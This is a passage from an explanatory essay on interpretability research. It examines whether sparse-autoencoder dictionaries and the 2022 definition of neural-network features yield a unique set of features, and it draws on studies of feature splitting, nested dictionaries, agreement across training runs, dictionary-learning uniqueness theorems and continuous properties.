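Ten latents with equal shares of the activity give an F of 10. If one latent has half of the activity and 100 others divide the rest equally, F is 20, even though there are 101 latents. F is therefore less sensitive than a simple count to large numbers of rarely active latents.

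With a penalty weight of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary widened, though a weight of 10 suppressed the features altogether. At 0.01, F kept growing over the whole range of widths. This may be because, under Dorrell's stopping condition, a new latent has to correct a larger error to be worth adding when the penalty is stronger, so extra latents stop helping sooner.

This need not contradict Chanin et al. or Peng et al., who found more splitting when fewer latents could be active. A strong penalty can reduce the number of latents worth having while also pushing the remaining ones to combine broad and specific properties.

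The plateau is evidence against endless splitting in these small networks, but we can infer little from it about any particular feature. F could stay the same while one set of latents replaced another. Properties that permanently lost their latents would not count as features under the reading that requires a feature to have its own latent at every larger size.

### Nested dictionaries

If the sparsity penalty breaks up broad latents, a different objective might preserve them. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries with smaller dictionaries nested inside them. Their largest dictionary, for Gemma 2 2B, had 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activations by themselves, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The training loss adds the errors of these four reconstructions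 to the error of the full dictionary's reconstruction.

A small model trained on children's stories illustrates the benefit of a nested dictionary. An ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one that responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and names. In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. In a nested dictionary, this gap would increase the training loss if the female-words latent were in the first group and the "Lily" latent in a later one, because the first group would have to reconstruct "Lily" without either latent. A nested dictionary of 25,000 latents kept a latent for female names without these gaps, alongside separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

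Bussmann and colleagues also repeated the first-letter test on Gemma. With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested dictionary and 0.49 for a comparable ordinary one. The nested dictionary used one latent per letter on average, compared with three for the ordinary one. However, it reconstructed the activations slightly less well, explaining 70% of their variance rather than 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, compares several designs at widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption increased with width in all of them, but only slightly in the nested design.

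Nested dictionaries largely keep broad latents alongside specific ones, which gives a property like "starts with S" a much better chance of counting as a feature under the reading that requires a latent at every larger size. This is partly built into the objective, which trains the first 2,048 latents to reconstruct the input without the others, so adding more latents puts little pressure on them to change. Within that first group, a specific latent can still absorb part of a broad one. The researcher chooses the group sizes, and a different choice could change which broad properties have a latent without gaps.

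## Does the definition pick out a single set of features?

A list of a network's features can be complete only if there is one right list, so that two people's lists could differ only in what each had missed. Under the 2022 definition, the list might depend on the larger network's size, initial random weights, training data or architecture.

### Different sizes

For a given training method, F(N) is the set of properties that reliably have a dedicated neuron at width N. The definition then formally gives exactly one set of features under each of the some-size, every-larger-size and stated-size readings, but the three sets can have little in common.

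In the invented example of image networks, F(10) contains "dog", F(100) contains the breeds and F(1,000) contains both. The some-size set therefore contains both broad and narrow properties, which is no problem in itself, since people also have words for both. But the set also includes every grouping that small networks make because they have too few neurons, such as "A or D", which the neuron fired for when a network had one neuron for four features.

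Suppose instead that splitting never ends, and that each time the network becomes ten times wider, narrower properties permanently replace all the old ones. If a feature must have its own neuron at every larger size, then nothing qualifies, whereas if it needs one at only some size, every generation of properties does. The ideal dictionaries that Dorrell analysed behave much like this, but most latents in the dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained persisted as the dictionary widened.

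A stated size avoids both extremes, but the set then depends on an arbitrary choice of width.

### Repeated training runs

Most of the evidence about repeated runs comes from dictionaries, which take little enough compute to train many times. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

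Each latent has one direction that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the reconstruction. An algorithm paired the latents of the two dictionaries one to one, once for each kind of direction, to maximize the average similarity. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% were for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

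Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another dictionary responded to short strings inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

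In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is much higher than 42%, but the model, the kind of layer and the width were different, and the matching rule was looser because it used only one of the two directions.

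About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. With longer training, the share of latents that rarely reappeared fell, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The definition, applied to latents, excludes a latent that appears in one run out of twenty, because a dictionary doesn't "reliably" have it. This leaves one smaller set of features rather than 96 competing sets, and its size depends on the cutoff. If "reliably" means in 95% of runs, about half of the latents qualify. Another 38% fall between these and the rare latents, so a more lenient cutoff would add many of them.

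Some evidence suggests that the excluded latents matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing a given number of stable latents from the reconstruction did more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less than half as often, but because four times as many were removed, their rarity doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Hardly any of those latents were stable, although their automatic descriptions could still score well. Unlike a plausible description alone, then, recurrence is evidence of something in the trained network.

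The recurring set also depends on the dictionary's training objective. The dictionaries above keep a fixed number of the most active latents. When dictionaries were trained with a penalty on total activity instead, about 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, at a similar number of active latents. However, the reconstruction explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between dictionaries trained with the penalty.

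Researchers have also tried to make dictionaries consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly trained a dictionary starting from those. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. But some latents moved during training towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction. Other researchers they list have tied latents to examples from the data, set target frequencies for groups of latents, trained on text that the model itself generated, or imposed an order on the latents.

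Runs can agree just because the method allows only one result. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the training problem's many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. Dorrell proves that when a dictionary is wide enough, every local optimum is as good as the best solution. For D datapoints, D(D + 1)/2 latents are enough, which is about 500 billion for a million datapoints. But a best solution at that width can have one latent for every datapoint, so it may reflect the dataset more than the network.

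All these runs used a single trained network, but the 2022 definition is about newly trained networks. Bricken and colleagues came closer to this by training two one-layer transformers from different starting weights, and a dictionary of 4,096 latents for each. For each latent in the first dictionary, they found the latent in the second whose activity correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two transformers' neurons in the same way.

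The low figure for neurons isn't evidence against the definition, which implies dedicated neurons only in networks much larger than these, which have 512 neurons each. The figure for latents is encouraging, though each latent also had eight times as many candidates to match. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some latents may have matched poorly because the two transformers learned different features, which would be a real difference between the networks, or because the dictionaries merely split the same features differently.

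### Different data and architectures

A set of directions can be the same in every run, and we may still learn little from it about what a network represents. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Barring ties, it gives the same answer every time for a given dataset, but the answer can change a lot from one dataset to another.

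Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents for two embedding models on five collections of text, including one with datasets built from Wikipedia and one without. Between 26% and 59% of the latents' directions had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in a dictionary trained on another collection. For principal components, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. When they compared latents by activity instead of direction, the range was about the same, 22% to 61%.

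Their theory predicts this kind of partial agreement. If the model has a fixed list of features and each dictionary finds the ones that are common in its own training data, two dictionaries should share the features that are common in both datasets. For example, a dictionary trained on chemistry papers and one trained on sports reports might both have latents for dates and negation, while only the first has one for selenium. In the actual comparison, latents that were more active in both datasets matched more often, as predicted.

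So the data affect which features a dictionary finds, but much of the list stays the same when the data change. The experiment used the same embedding model throughout, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on chemistry papers would represent the same things as one trained on sports reports, which is what matters for the definition's larger network.

There is less evidence for different architectures. Some neurons recur across families of language models, and Bricken and colleagues also point to neurons that Anthropic had found earlier in one-layer models with SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons respond to fewer things. Those models had neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capital letters, and the later dictionaries had latents for all three. This fits the definition well, because a property that was a direction in one network was a neuron in another.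 But these are a few striking cases that researchers recognised by description, so we can't infer from them what share of the features would carry over.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Mathematicians have studied a similar question for decades. Suppose that each data vector y is a combination of a few columns of an unknown matrix A:

y = Aa

where a is a list of m coefficients, at most k of them nonzero. Given only the data, can one recover A?

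Sparsity can pick out a single set of features without any appeal to neurons. Suppose that some images contain a cat and others contain a car. With directions for "cat" and "car", each image needs one direction. With directions for cat+car and cat−car, an image of a cat needs half of each, so it needs two. The sparser description is the natural one, so sparsity excludes the mixtures. If every image contained both a cat and a car, in varying strengths, both descriptions would use two directions and sparsity would give no reason to prefer either.

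*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which the dictionary A is unique. No dictionary is strictly unique, because one can always reorder the columns, or double a column and halve its coefficients. Apart from such changes, A is unique if it satisfies the "spark condition" and there are enough varied examples. The spark condition says that two different lists of coefficients, each with at most k nonzero entries, never produce the same vector. Equivalently, any 2k columns of A are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others.

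The proof is short when k = 1. Suppose the data include one vector along each of the m columns of A, and another matrix B, also with m columns, describes each of these vectors using a single column. Every column of A must then be a multiple of some column of B. Two columns of A can't be multiples of the same column of B, because they would then be multiples of each other, which the spark condition forbids. So the columns of A and B match one to one.

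For larger k, the proof needs examples of every combination of k columns. Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random examples of each are enough. With 100 columns and k = 2, there are 4,950 combinations, so 14,850 examples are enough. With 16,384 columns and k = 64, as in the GPT-2 dictionaries, the same formula gives about 10¹⁸² examples.

That number is sufficient but not necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove that far fewer combinations can be enough to recover some or all of the original columns. Their guarantees also cover noisy data and dictionaries with more columns than necessary, which matters here because nobody knows how many features a network has.

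The classical results compare dictionaries of the same size with the same limit on active latents. Peng and colleagues extend the comparison to other sizes and limits. They assume that a model's activations are exactly sums of at most K directions from a list of M, with positive strengths, and that the directions satisfy a slightly stronger version of the spark condition. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths varied enough that no finite number of simpler patterns could cover them. Any rival dictionary must satisfy the same condition on its directions. Then:

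- an exact dictionary with M latents and a limit of K active ones must be the original list, apart from its order
- no exact dictionary, however wide, can manage with fewer than K active latents
- an exact dictionary with fewer than M latents must use at least 2K of them on some input.

If K is 32, a dictionary with even one fewer latent needs at least 64 latents for some input. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who describes the view from a window and coins the word "sidewalktree". It replaces two words with one, but the person then needs a second new word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree without a sidewalk. The proof links each original direction to the latents that another dictionary uses to rebuild it. If that dictionary uses fewer than 2K latents for every input, there are enough links to match each original direction to a different latent, so the dictionary has at least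 M latents.

The assumption about combinations excludes a lot, including the earlier example of coloured shapes, where no shape is both red and blue and every property has a strength of exactly 1. The example therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, even though describing a blue square takes two active latents in the six-latent dictionary and only one in the nine-latent dictionary. If the strengths varied independently, a single "blue square" latent could rebuild only one ratio of blue to square. Real text is somewhere between the example and the assumption, because strengths probably do vary but many combinations of K concepts never occur. The theorem also doesn't rule out a different dictionary with more than M latents and a limit of K or more, although the definition is mainly about wider networks.

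The theorem also doesn't show that such a list exists. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it could be used to argue the opposite. An exact sparse description would have to be unique, but dictionaries trained on the same activations disagree, so perhaps there is no exact sparse description. They reply that real dictionaries are too small and only approximate, so the theory guarantees only the most common features. The unstable latents in GPT-2 were indeed rarer than the stable ones. But in Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that many latents without a counterpart were active more often than some that appeared in every run, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

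### When one feature implies another

The uniqueness of directions fails in an interesting way when one feature occurs only together with another. Suppose that a network represents "dog" with direction a and strength s, and "labrador" with direction b and strength t. For any positive number λ,

sa + tb = (s + λt)a + t(b − λa)

The right-hand side also describes the activations using two features. With s = 1, t = 0.6 and λ = 0.5, the strength of "dog" becomes 1.3, and the direction for "labrador" becomes b − 0.5a. The activations are the same for every value of λ, so no experiment on the activations alone can distinguish these descriptions.

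But each feature is active on the same pictures in both descriptions. "Labrador" has the same strength t as before. "Dog" has the strength s + λt, which is above zero exactly when the picture contains a dog, because every labrador is a dog. If labradors could occur without dogs, the new "dog" latent would also be active on pictures with a labrador and no dog, where the old one is not. The uniqueness theorem requires every combination of features to occur, including labradors without dogs, so it excludes this example.

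This ambiguity is a limited problem for the definition, which depends more on what a neuron responds to than on its direction. Both descriptions have one unit for dogs and one for labradors. The strength of the responses does differ, because in the second description a labrador excites the dog unit more than another dog present at the same strength would.

The ambiguity also affects how to interpret comparisons between runs. If a and b are at right angles and have length 1, the cosine similarity between the two labrador directions is 1/√(1 + λ²), which is below 0.7 when λ is above about 1.02. A comparison of directions could therefore count labrador latents from two dictionaries as different even if they are active on exactly the same pictures. This may explain some of the disagreement between runs, although it clearly doesn't explain Paulo and Belrose's Supreme Court example.

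### Continuous properties

Curve detectors, the definition's own example, are a difficult case for uniqueness because they divide up a continuous property, the orientation of a curve. Suppose a network has ten curve neurons, each covering 36 degrees, and a network twice as wide has twenty, each covering 18. Two narrower neurons have then replaced the one for curves between 0 and 36 degrees. If this splitting continues as networks widen, every arc that some network uses is a feature under the some-size reading, while none is under the every-larger-size reading. Even at a single size, one training run might start its arcs at 0 degrees and another at 10, unless something like the pixel grid favours certain angles.

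We would need experiments to tell whether wider image networks divide orientation more finely, but the geometry shows why there might be no natural way to divide it. Suppose a layer represents an orientation θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. A later layer can measure how close a curve's orientation is to an angle φ by multiplying the two coordinates by cos φ and sin φ respectively and adding the results. This works equally well for every φ, so the direction for 30 degrees is no more natural a feature than the direction for 31.

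Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, discussed such cases in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Each direction on the circle has a fixed meaning, so it behaves like an ordinary feature, but counting every direction would give infinitely many features. Olah writes that the 2022 paper had confused the claim that features add up and scale like vectors with the claim that each feature has only one dimension. He thinks the first claim matters more. The whole circle could then be one feature, with a position on the circle as its value.

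When Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries on points of a circle, the arcs narrowed and the loss kept falling slightly as latents were added, until there were dozens of them. So in this case the arcs depend on how many latents the researcher allows.

When the points' distance from the centre also varied, as it would if some curves were fainter than others, adding latents stopped helping once there were about twice as many as the property has dimensions. For a circle, that means four latents, probably one for each direction along two axes. The circle is then no longer divided endlessly, but the choice of latents is still ambiguous, because if all orientations are equally common, rotating the four latents together by any angle gives an equally good dictionary.

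To explore which outcome is more likely in real dictionaries, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^(1+α), and that covering a continuous feature with n latents reduces its loss as 1/n^β. If β is less than α, latents pile up on the common continuous features, and the number of features that N latents find grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

They tentatively estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from the activity of latents in existing dictionaries. They measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. With that β and an α of 0.5, a dictionary 100 times as wide would find only about 25 times as many features. But they consider hollow spheres less realistic than shapes with varying strengths.

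Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied continuous properties in Llama 3.1 8B, including temperature, colour, age and the year, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. Moving the activations gradually from the typical point for Wednesday to the one for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so the points in between are meaningful too. Dictionaries of five designs represented such a property with many partly overlapping latents, each covering a limited range of values, rather than with the smallest possible group of latents or with latents that divided it into separate arcs.

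Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the disagreement between training runs, because many different sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues have some evidence for a related idea. Their unstable latents rarely reappeared individually in other runs, but the space those latents spanned closely matched from run to run. That space was large, however, with an effective dimension about 60% of the layer's, compared with about 80% for the stable latents, so the match is less striking than it sounds.

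Gerasimov and colleagues give a clearer example using artificial data, which they built in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 with directions in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 in almost every run, but a typical latent for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The dictionaries found the plane but not the 20 features in it. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction between recovering a feature and identifying it. If features had to recur across runs to count, none of the 20 would qualify, although the data contained them. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all instability in real dictionaries arises this way.

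One remedy is to define a feature by a group of neurons instead of a single one. Orientation would then be one feature, regardless of how many neurons cover it or where their arcs begin. The 2022 wording would have to change, because no single neuron represents orientation. The definition would also need a rule for which neurons form a group, since otherwise any collection could count. Olah suggests looking for continuity. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the days belong to one continuous feature. Curve detectors pass a similar test, since adjacent neurons respond in turn as a curve rotates.

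Bhalla and colleagues tried to group latents automatically, based on which ones tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. They found groups for temperature, colour and political bias this way. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions worked poorly, because latents for different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions.

Even with groups, the division into features isn't always obvious. In most of the dictionaries, some of the latents for years responded to the last digit, so they were active for every tenth year, and others carried information about the decade. These could be described as one feature, the year, or as two, the decade and the last digit.
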